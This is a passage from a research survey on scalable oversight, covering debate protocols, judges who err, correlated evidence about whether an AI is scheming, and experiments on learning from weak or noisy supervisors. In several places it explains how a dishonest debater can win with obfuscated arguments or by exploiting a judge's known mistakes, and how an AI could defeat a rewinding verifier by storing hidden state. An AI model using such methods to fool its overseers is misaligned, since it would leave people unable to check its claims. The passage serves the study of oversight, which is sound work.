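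Neither of the 2026 papers involves inferring anyone's goals. In Kosoy and Pathak's setting, the reward is a known function of the action and outcome, and in Aryal and colleagues' setting, the designers fix the agent's rewards. Partial hypotheses could describe a person with less false precision than complete ones, but a learner would still need a normative assumption to infer the person's goals from their behaviour.

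Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda avoid that step by aiming only at imitation, but they still assume that the true hypothesis is in the class. Their learner tracks the models of a person that best explain the person's actions so far. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the person what to do. Suppose that, under three models, the chance that a rater would block a message is 60, 70 and 80 per cent. The learner blocks it with probability 0.6, passes it with probability 0.2 and asks with probability 0.2. As long as the true model is among those it tracks, it never takes an action with higher probability than the person would, and it asks less often as the models come to agree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use this to bound the chance of any event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge.

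This guarantee needs no model of human error, but the learner copies the errors too, so it would approve courteous frauds as often as the raters do. The guarantee also depends on tracking several models at once, whereas ordinary training produces a single network. And if the true model of the person isn't in the class, all the models the learner tracks may agree on an action the person would never take, and the learner would then take it without asking.

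## How debate theory relaxed its perfect judge

Instead of inferring what people want from their behaviour, developers can ask people to judge an AI's answers, but this stops working when the answers are too hard for people to evaluate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge, so that each exposes the other's mistakes. They proved that this works in an ideal case, where the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is never wrong. Theorists have since worked out in some detail what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, but they have made much less progress on judges who make mistakes.

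### The ideal debate

In a debate, two AIs, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. In an example by Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can change the judge's mind with another statement.

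The judge sees only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument. But if both debaters choose the strongest reply at every turn, that line is evidence about all the others, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about their opening moves. The proposal relies on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Irving and colleagues modeled the judge as a fast algorithm to find out how much debate could achieve. On its own, this judge can answer only questions that it can compute directly. If one AI supplies evidence, the judge can also check answers that have short proofs. If two AIs debate and always make the best possible move, the judge can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

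For example, Alice and Bob can debate how many primes there are below 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers, which is far too many for any judge to check. Alice states the total and how many of the primes are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points out which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 100 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Bob plays perfectly, Alice can win only by giving the correct total at the start.

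The proof needs a judge who is right about every number the debate could reach. Suppose the judge mistakes one composite number, c, for a prime. Alice can overstate the total by one and, at every split, assign the extra prime to the half that contains c. Bob has to dispute that half each time, because Alice's figures for all the other halves are correct. The debate ends at c, where the judge sides with Alice. A debater who knows which number the judge gets wrong can therefore win with a false total, even if the judge errs on only one number in 10^30.

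Irving and colleagues expected human judges to make mistakes. They discuss *belief bias*, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. Their suggestions include taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and avoiding questions on which people judge badly. As with the marketplace's raters, a vote can't remove an error that most judges share. They argue that debate should work for any judge above some threshold of ability, but say experiments are needed to find out whether people are above it.

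### Debaters with limited computing power

The first problems came from the assumption about the debaters. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and fixed several problems by changing the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous term and decide what it meant only after hearing the reply. *Cross-examination* prevents this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that hasn't heard the reply. But Barnes and Christiano also found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. This became known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and they had no fix for it.

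Suppose x is the product of two large random primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters know from a fast test that this is false. Alice splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of the ten claims is false, but to find out which, Bob would have to factor x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If Bob picks a range at random, Alice splits it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. After 20 rounds of this, the chance that Bob's range still contains the factor is one in 10^20.

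The judge makes no mistakes in this example, since anyone can check whether a given number divides x. A debater with unlimited computing power would factor x and win. The problem comes entirely from Bob's limited computing power, so a better judge would not help.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs computing time of order T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge answers the same number of questions however long the argument is.

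But somebody has to produce the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short in a form an AI can follow can be impossibly long in a form a person can check. Alice would have to document every part of a large program so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible objection.

### A judge whose answers vary

The 2023 paper also relaxed the assumption about the judge. In its main theorem, a judge who hears the same question twice may give different answers. Each question has its own probability of a "yes", and the judge draws each answer independently.

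Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It has to leave out studies with clear flaws, but people disagree about what counts as a clear flaw. To exclude a study, Alice must state the probability that a person would call it flawed, say three quarters. If Bob disputes that probability, a group of raters judges the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

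Arguments that depend on chance were a problem for the 2018 version. A dishonest debater could choose the "random" outcomes so that each looked plausible but the combination was extremely unlikely. In the 2023 protocol, Alice states the probability of a "yes" at each step, then each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers, drops any whole part and records a "yes" if the result is no higher than the stated probability. As long as one debater picks honestly, the other can't control the outcome.

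Alice could still misstate every probability by a little. In an argument of 1,000 steps, shifts of a tenth of a percentage point could add up to a completely different conclusion, while each one is too small for the judge to notice without answering about a million times. The theorem therefore requires a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how much small changes in the judge's answers can change the conclusion. For any other judge J′ in place of the actual judge J,

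|Pr(conclusion is "yes" with J) − Pr(conclusion is "yes" with J′)| < K · D,

where D is the largest difference between their probabilities of answering "yes" to any one question. At K = 5, judges who differ by at most 1 percentage point on every question reach conclusions whose probabilities differ by less than 5 points.

The judge then has to give on the order of K² answers, however long the argument is. The honest debater wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and the majority verdict of repeated debates is more reliable. The advantage disappears when K reaches about √T, which is 100 for an argument of 10,000 steps. The constants are also large, and the protocol as written needs about 20 million answers at K = 1. The theorem is therefore more informative about how the number of answers grows than about how many a debate would need.

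The judge in this theorem can be inconsistent but not wrong, because the theorem has no standard of correctness apart from the judge's answers. If three quarters of people would call a sound study flawed, Alice wins by excluding it and stating that probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem what happens when the judge answers some subset of questions incorrectly, whether that subset is random or chosen by an adversary.

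### Stable arguments

The main advantage of debate is that the judge and the debaters look at only a small part of the argument, and writing out the whole argument gives that up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to splitting claims into smaller ones but gives Bob an easier task. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, until the judge settles the last one. Alice earns a reward only by predicting the direction of Bob's error, and she earns little if the error is small.

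In the example with the large primes, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the range she picks probably doesn't contain it, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If Alice splits that range into ten again, Bob's estimates are off by about a hundredth. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an error that neither debater can find.

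The proof shows that for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who can ensure that Alice gains almost nothing by lying, on average over many questions. It has two weaknesses. The proof constructs Bob from the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows that such a Bob exists, but training would still have to find one. Bob's size also grows with 2^{3q}, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is about a billion at q = 10, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time.

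Under Bob's new task, small doubts about many subclaims can defeat an honest debater's correct argument. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, a 10 per cent doubt about each could, in the worst case, make it certain that one of them is false. An honest Alice is therefore sure of winning only with a *stable* argument. A step is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρp, however the errors are correlated. For a conclusion that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10.

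The first version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

A true claim fails under this protocol if nobody can find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a delicate correct argument from an obfuscated false one. Mathematical proofs are usually delicate, since one wrong step ruins them, and they suggest that debaters could give those to a proof checker. One researcher who commented on the work admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Someone suggested in reply that it should change most people's views, because obfuscation now threatens only the protocol's ability to confirm true claims.

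### How many checks it takes to catch a lie

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace Bob's probabilities with random checks. Suppose Alice claims that most published papers in some field support a certain modelling assumption, and says that two thirds of them do. Bob picks one of those supporting papers at random and challenges it. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support the assumption, so Alice must have misdescribed at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. Bob's chance of picking one of these is at least

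(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob doesn't need to know which papers Alice has misdescribed, or anything else about them.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. One misdescribed paper is enough to change the majority, and if Bob checked one of the 50 at random, he would find the error only one time in 50. To be certain, he would have to check all 50. The rules instead let Bob object that the claim is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. Li and colleagues think this is fair when the evidence depends on human judgment, because a conclusion that one misjudged paper could reverse deserves suspicion anyway.

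The same method works for other ways of combining subclaims. A set of subclaims is *decisive* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, using the smallest total weight that lets the weights in every decisive set add up to at least 1. Complexity theorists call this total *fractional block sensitivity*, and it equals the stability parameter ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a decisive set. Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so he picks one she answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ.

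A debate usually has several levels, because Alice has to defend the chosen subclaim by splitting it too. With d levels, Bob follows the lie all the way to the judge with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so catching it takes about ρ^d debates on average. To check everything, the judge would have to answer q^d questions. The table compares three ways of drawing a conclusion from 99 subclaims, with the same kind of step at each of three levels.

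| What Alice claims at each step | ρ | Average number of debates to catch a lie, at most |
|---|---|---|
| A majority is true, with two thirds said to be true | 4 | 64 |
| A majority is true, with 50 said to be true | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 are true | 99 | 970,299 |

In the first row, about 190 debates are enough to catch the lie with 95 per cent probability. In the last row, random checks save nothing, since a full search also takes 99^3 questions. Alice's false argument about the factors of x is of this kind, because it needs every range to be free of factors. If the rules cap ρ below ten, Bob can object at once.

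The guarantee is also stronger than the 2025 one. It holds for each question separately, not just on average. Honest play is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the earlier protocol Bob's best strategy depended on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about the judge only by asking questions. Suppose the argument has d levels, every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the bottom-level questions are all different. Any checker that asks m questions must leave largely unexamined some set of questions whose answers, if reversed, would reverse the correct conclusion. Reversing the judge's answers on that set would change the checker's probability of accepting the claim by at most m/ρ^d. A checker that is right 95 per cent of the time with either judge must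 therefore ask at least 0.9 · ρ^d questions, which is 58 when ρ = 4 and there are three levels. The limit applies even if the checker sees the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help.

Classical proof systems get past such limits by using the code of the computation they check. Li and colleagues doubt that this could work with people, because it would require reading the code that implements human judgment.

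### Spot checks with a single AI

Debate also assumes that the two AIs are equally able and that one of them argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi think this may be unrealistic, and their paper *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) uses only one AI. An earlier theorem rules out a one-AI protocol for arbitrary computations that consult a judge. The paper therefore considers *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if up to a share η of the judge's answers change.

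The AI lists every question in the computation with the answer it claims the judge would give, and a verifier checks a random sample of these answers with the real judge. If the AI's result is wrong, more than a fraction η of the listed answers must be false. At η = 0.01, a sample of 300 includes at least one false answer with 95 per cent probability.

Checking that the AI listed the right questions is harder, because later questions can depend on earlier answers. An AI that knew which entries the verifier would check could also make up the list as it went along. In one version of the protocol, the AI first sends checksums, short strings computed from the list, which later entries have to match. Another version uses cryptography and needs only about 1/η answers from the judge, however long the computation is. These computations are a special case of stable arguments, with a sensitivity of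 order 1/η at most.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking by relying on developers' ability to save and restore an AI's state. The verifier asks for one entry, rewinds the AI to the moment before the question and asks for another. The AI has no memory of the first question, so it can't use it to adjust its second answer. In a test with a simple image classifier as the judge, the verifier needed about 76 answers to check computations that consulted the judge up to 67 million times. The guarantee fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

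### When the judge's answers are wrong

The theorems on debate and on single AIs prove that the outcome matches what the judge's answers imply. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that this line of work treats human judgments as defining what is correct. An error that the judge makes consistently therefore becomes part of the "truth" that an honest debater defends.

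Suppose the online marketplace asks whether fewer than 10 per cent of its messages are frauds. The true figure is 15 per cent, but the raters mark the courteous frauds (8 per cent of messages) as legitimate, so their answers imply only 7 per cent. An AI that answers "yes" can win any of these debates, and a single AI can prove the same answer to a verifier. An AI that gives the true figure loses as soon as the debate reaches a courteous fraud.

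Stability and robustness give some protection. If the judge has a 0.1 per cent chance of erring on each question, then by the definition of stability an argument with ρ = 4 and three levels has at most a 64 × 0.1 = 6.4 per cent chance of going wrong. But if the judge always gets a certain question wrong, the chance of error on that question is 100 per cent, so the bound is useless. Robustness also protects against consistent errors, as long as they affect few enough answers. Chen and colleagues justify robustness partly on the grounds that people make mistakes. In the marketplace, the correct answer would survive errors on up to 5 per cent of messages, but the raters err on 8 per cent.

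Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes by the user who checks claims. The user accepts a claim only if it passes several small checks, such as whether two talks in a conference schedule clash. Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability at most one half, even counting the user's mistakes. Seven checks then reduce the chance of accepting it to less than 1 per cent. But if the user wrongly fails a true claim on 5 per cent of checks, the claim passes all seven only 70 per cent of the time. Both error rates have to come from knowledge of the task. That is realistic for schedules, but nobody has such figures for judgments such as whether a plan is ethical.

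### A judge who is wrong on unknown questions

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, the 2018 paper's first author, proposed a protocol for a judge who is wrong on at most a share η of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a share η of questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives every possible set of errors within that limit.

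With η = 0.08, this protects the marketplace. The raters' answers imply that 7 per cent of messages are frauds. Bob can mark another 8 per cent as frauds, which brings the total to 15 per cent, so Alice can't establish that it is below 10 per cent. If the raters had found only 1 per cent, Bob could have raised the figure to 9 per cent at most, and Alice would have won. The protocol approves a claim only if it would hold despite errors of this size. It doesn't identify which messages the raters misjudge, so Alice would also lose if their 7 per cent were correct.

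Bob's rule has to cover every question that could come up, which makes it far too large to write down. Irving suggests replacing the rule with a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. Whenever the debate reaches a question, the protocol asks Cliff whether to mark it and then resets Cliff, so that earlier questions can't influence the answer. The protocol also tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to make sure Cliff doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out a good strategy for the whole debate before it begins, and Irving did not know how to avoid this. It is also unclear what the protocol achieves when the debaters have limited computing power, since Bob can then mark only sets of questions that are easy to describe.

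A more basic difficulty is that η applies to a whole distribution of possible questions, whereas the limit in the liar games counted the answers actually given. A debate may reach only a few unusual questions, so even if people are wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally encounter, trained debaters might direct every debate to that 1 per cent. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask and could apply η to those instead, but they would still have to assume something about how often people get them right.

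One commenter asked how anyone could verify η by experiment when many of the relevant questions have no known correct answers. A reply gave two partial solutions. For some questions, a team of experts with plenty of time gives more accurate answers than an ordinary judge, so researchers can compare the two, provided they know which distribution to sample from. Developers could also raise η until the protocol starts to block useful work and then lower it a little. The reply conceded that this second option "isn't amazing", and it sets η by how high it can go without blocking useful work rather than by how often judges err.

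The same commenter made a stronger objection. Suppose the judge can tell whether any program eventually stops, and the debate is about one program that Alice can't analyse alone. If η is a share of all possible programs, the questions that bear on this one are such a tiny part that Bob can mark all of them, and Alice has no way to win.

The commenter assumed that Bob chooses the rule after seeing the question, which he does in the version with Cliff. Developers could measure η on a narrower set of questions, all relevant to the topic of the debate, so that Bob couldn't mark them all. But they would then need to know how often people are wrong about that topic in particular.

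### Evidence that is wrong together

A debate can also go wrong in how it combines its subclaims. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider plans to have AI agents do alignment research. The agents and human researchers would combine many results into one estimate of the probability that the next AI is *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Even if each result is sound within its stated uncertainty, the estimate can be badly wrong when the results share an assumption.

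Suppose there is a 10 per cent prior chance that the next AI is scheming, and ten studies all clear it. Each study would always clear an honest AI, and would clear a scheming one half the time. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that the AI is scheming falls to about 1 in 9,000. If the studies all rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, and so are all wrong together, the chance is still about 1 in 19.

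Bowkis and colleagues expect such connections to be common. AI agents share training data and often weights, and human reviewers share biases. Training on human approval also tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Some connections may involve several studies at once without showing up in any pair.

They argue that existing protocols, including debate, have no good way to combine evidence of this kind. Irving and colleagues had already listed the problem in 2018. They suggested that one debater could summarize all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, but were not sure this would give the right result in general.

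Stable arguments deal with part of the problem by allowing for the worst case. Suppose a conclusion needs the support of a majority of ten studies, all ten support it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least five studies are wrong is about 0.16 per cent. If the studies fail in two groups of five, and the groups never fail at the same time, the chance is 20 per cent. Here ρ is 2, so stability guarantees only that the chance is no higher than 20 per cent. This bound prevents overconfidence, but it doesn't get any lower when the errors really are independent. A developer who needs a risk estimate below 1 per cent would have to know how the errors are related. The protocol of Li and colleagues doesn't help with that, because everyone has to agree beforehand on the rule for drawing a conclusion from the subclaims.

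Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that a question can always be split into parts that people can judge. For example, someone assessing an AI's safety might have to decide how far the results of an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model apply to a much larger one, and experts disagree about this kind of question. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often this is true in alignment research is an open question.

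Basing the assessment on a few key studies could reduce the correlation problem, but the result would then depend on the judgment of the agent that selects them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents produce a few new studies from which another agent can predict the findings of the larger collection. They also propose testing directly whether agents can forecast sets of related events.

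## Experiments on learning from imperfect supervisors

The theorems on label errors describe idealized learners, so a trained neural network could be more or less robust than they predict. Experiments on real networks have used random wrong labels, labels from a weaker model, mislabelled preferences, and judges who are easily misled.

### Image classifiers trained on mostly wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on correctly labelled images plus copies of them with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 randomly labelled copies of each image. A random label is right one time in ten, so with 100 copies an image had a 10.9 per cent chance of having the correct label and a 9.9 per cent chance of having any particular wrong one. A convolutional network, a standard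 design for images, still classified 91 per cent of the test images correctly.

Networks tolerated less noise on harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a larger network reached 85 per cent accuracy with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, a network had the right category among its five best guesses 70 per cent of the time. The simplest network, a perceptron, reached only 40 per cent accuracy on MNIST at the highest noise level.

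Random errors increased the amount of data needed, as the theorems predict. With r random labels per correct one, the correct digit's share of the labels exceeds each wrong digit's by 1/(1 + r). Detecting a difference that small takes a number of labels of order (1 + r)². Only one in every 1 + r of these labels is known to be correct, so the number of known correct labels needed should grow in proportion to 1 + r. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 of them at r = 10 and 10,000 at r = 50. This fivefold increase is close to the factor of 4.6 that this rough argument predicts.

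Networks learn by adjusting their weights after each batch of examples. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that within a batch, the adjustments due to random labels roughly cancel, while those due to correct labels add up. Larger batches made training more robust to label noise. When the researchers used a formula to simulate an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as label noise increased.

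They also tested structured noise, making some wrong digits more common than others, such as those a network most easily confuses with the right one. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one, and then it dropped.

In all these tests, the wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular image. No recognizable style of 7 was mostly labeled 1, so the data contained nothing like the courteous frauds that the marketplace's raters approve. Rolnick and colleagues also stress that they studied noise without an adversary.

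### The dispute over human error

Optimists about alignment could argue from the MNIST result that biased human ratings might make an AI slightly worse without making it dangerous, since a network can learn digits even with twenty noisy labels for every correct one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answers that human errors are systematic, so a good predictor of ratings learns them too. An AI that then seeks the highest ratings will favour the cases that raters get wrong. The experiment supports part of this answer, because the robustness disappeared once a wrong label was as common as the right one. Courteous frauds get the wrong label more often than the right one.

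Optimists can reply that a real network is not a perfect predictor of ratings. A language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of text, and training on ratings changes it only a little afterwards. A model trained on pictures labelled "apple" or "not apple" could learn to recognize apples or to predict what its raters will write. These two rules give different answers for a picture of a note that offers the rater money to write "apple". If the model already has a concept of apples, a few thousand ratings may be enough for training to select that concept, and training may stop before the model learns the raters' weaknesses. Pessimists respond that human text also contains a great deal about how people can be fooled, so pretraining also makes raters' mistakes easier to predict.

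The theorems aren't enough to answer this question, because they describe the rule that best fits the labels rather than the rule a pretrained network reaches after brief training. Experiments with random label errors aren't enough either. The test needs a supervisor whose mistakes have causes and a student that might be right where the supervisor is wrong.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

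Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built such a test at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They then measured the share of the gap that the student recovered:

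(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one of their image experiments, for example, the supervisor was right on 56.6 per cent of images and the ceiling was 74.9 per cent. A student that merely copied its supervisor would have recovered none of the 18.3-point gap. The actual student reached 64.2 per cent, so it recovered 7.6 points, or about 42 per cent of the gap.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task.

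| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each labelling for a slightly larger one |
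| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the answers, without the preferences |

On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent when the student's loss also rewarded confident answers that contradicted the supervisor. This works only if the student's confident answers tend to be right. The added reward slightly hurt smaller students, and no method helped on every task.

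The worst results were on predicting preferences, the task closest to alignment practice because it produces the reward model in RLHF. Extra training on the answers added 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to AIs more capable than their raters. But the "correct" labels for this task were themselves human preferences, so a mistake that most raters share would count as correct. Even a student that recovered the whole gap could have learned that mistake.

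### Which errors a student copies

A student with unlimited labels from one supervisor should eventually imitate that supervisor perfectly and lose its advantage. Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against correct labels often rose and then fell within one pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 on the preference task. But finding the peak requires correct labels, so this is not a usable method.

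Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer. A small model's mistakes may follow patterns that a larger model can't easily represent, in which case they are effectively random noise to the student.

To test this, Burns and colleagues compared supervisors with equal accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal features for a set of science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce every mistake, and it was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as that supervisor's, the student was far more accurate than the labels it learned from. In a third version, they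 randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Another test made the supervisor as easy as possible to imitate by adding its verdict to the text of every question. Plain training then recovered an average of 0.2 per cent of the gap, compared with about 20 per cent on the original tasks. With the confidence reward, the share fell from about 80 per cent to about 5 per cent.

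These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Pretrained students correct many mistakes that have real causes, which the MNIST experiment could not have shown. But they do so because those mistakes are hard to imitate, and an AI trained on human writing may be able to imitate human mistakes much more easily than those of a small model. Burns and colleagues name this as a main difference between their experiment and the problem they care about. Another is that the students may have already seen the answers to many of the tasks in human text, which would make those answers easier to draw out. The image experiment avoided this second problem because its student had never trained on category labels.

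*A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case where a strong model already knows the facts and needs to learn only a style of answering from a weaker model. In one example, the weak model is told to answer like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it answers in good pirate style but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The strong model should learn the style without the mistake.

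In their theorem, fine-tuning balances following the weak labels against staying close to the original model. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the weight on the labels, and s² the variance of the supervisor's errors. The fine-tuned model's expected squared error is then at least

λ²s².

At λ = 1 the student takes on all of the supervisor's error, and at λ = 0.5 it takes on at least a quarter. Near λ = 0 the supervisor's error no longer carries over, but the student keeps its old way of answering, which adds a separate error.

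The proposed remedy is to show the strong model several of the weak model's answers in its prompt, have it write new answers in the same style, and train it on those. The new answers take their style from the examples and their facts from the strong model. In the theorem, the risk that the strong model picks up the wrong style falls exponentially with the number of examples shown.

Although the errors in this theorem are random, fine-tuning can't average them away as the MNIST networks did, because the theorem treats each question separately and gives it a single noisy label. The limit is therefore best read as applying to a student that memorizes its labels. The remedy also depends on the examples being wrong about facts but right about what people want. If a prompt showed the marketplace's raters repeatedly approving courteous frauds, a strong model might well infer that approving them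 was the intended rule.

*DC-W2S* (2026) discards some of the weak labels and uses the most useful subsets to train models that score steps of reasoning in biology. It attributes strong students' advantage to their better internal representations, which fits the finding that a student corrects the mistakes its own features don't predict.

### Preferences with wrong labels

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of answers, a family of methods called *preference optimization*. Im and Li (2025) examine how wrong labels affect these methods in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in one popular preference dataset are wrong.

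They consider two sources of error. In *mislabelled* data, each preference is reversed with the same probability η. In *uncertain* data, the chance of a reversal depends on how close the two answers are in quality. With r for the true quality of an answer and ω for the rater's uncertainty, the rater picks answer A over answer B with probability

σ( (r(A) − r(B)) / ω ),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the answers are equally good. At ω = 1, a rater picks an answer that is better by 2 units about 88 per cent of the time. At ω = 4 this falls to 62 per cent.

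The theorem pictures the model's internal representations of the training examples as two clusters that call for opposite preferences. If the clusters are far enough apart, the model's error stays close to zero for all η up to a limit just below one half. That limit approaches one half as the number of labels grows. For less concentrated clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as

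1 / (γ²(1 − 2η)²),

leaving out logarithms, where γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. The factor involving η is the one that Angluin and Laird found for random flips. Halving γ takes four times as many labels.

Im and Li tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on two sets of statements about how an AI might behave. They reversed between 0 and 50 per cent of the preference labels and averaged ten runs at each level. The model's representations separated the two clusters widely in the set about willingness to make deals with agents the AI can't communicate with, and less widely in the set about the desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy held up at higher error rates on the first set. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions separated the clusters more and was more robust, while a smaller model separated them less and was less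 robust. The same faulty labels can therefore harm some models more than others.

Under both kinds of error, a rater is more likely than not to prefer the better answer in every pair, so neither represents a rater who consistently prefers flattery. Im and Li expect the theorem to apply when each pair has its own error probability, with the average in place of η. That seems reasonable for two tight clusters, but that model leaves out any separate group of answers, like the courteous frauds, on which raters are mostly wrong. Good theory and matching evidence now indicate that random errors in preference labels mainly increase the amount of data needed, but the study did not test biased errors.

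### Debates with a weaker judge

Developers might get better labels by letting AIs argue before the judge decides, as in the debate proposals. Two studies from 2026 tested this with existing models as debaters, without training them to persuade the judge.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three short turns. They debated each pair twice, once with the arguments in each order, for a total of 200 debates. Judges picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

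Among 92 people who judged one debate each, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people talked with a single AI that argued for one statement, true or false. Their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 per cent), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

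AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent (p = 0.068, not significant at the usual 0.05 level). GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent (p < 0.01). The GPT-5.2 result is tentative because it is barely significant and the 200 debates cover only 100 different questions. Most of the larger models were also right so often before the debates that a debate could mislead them on more questions than it could help with.

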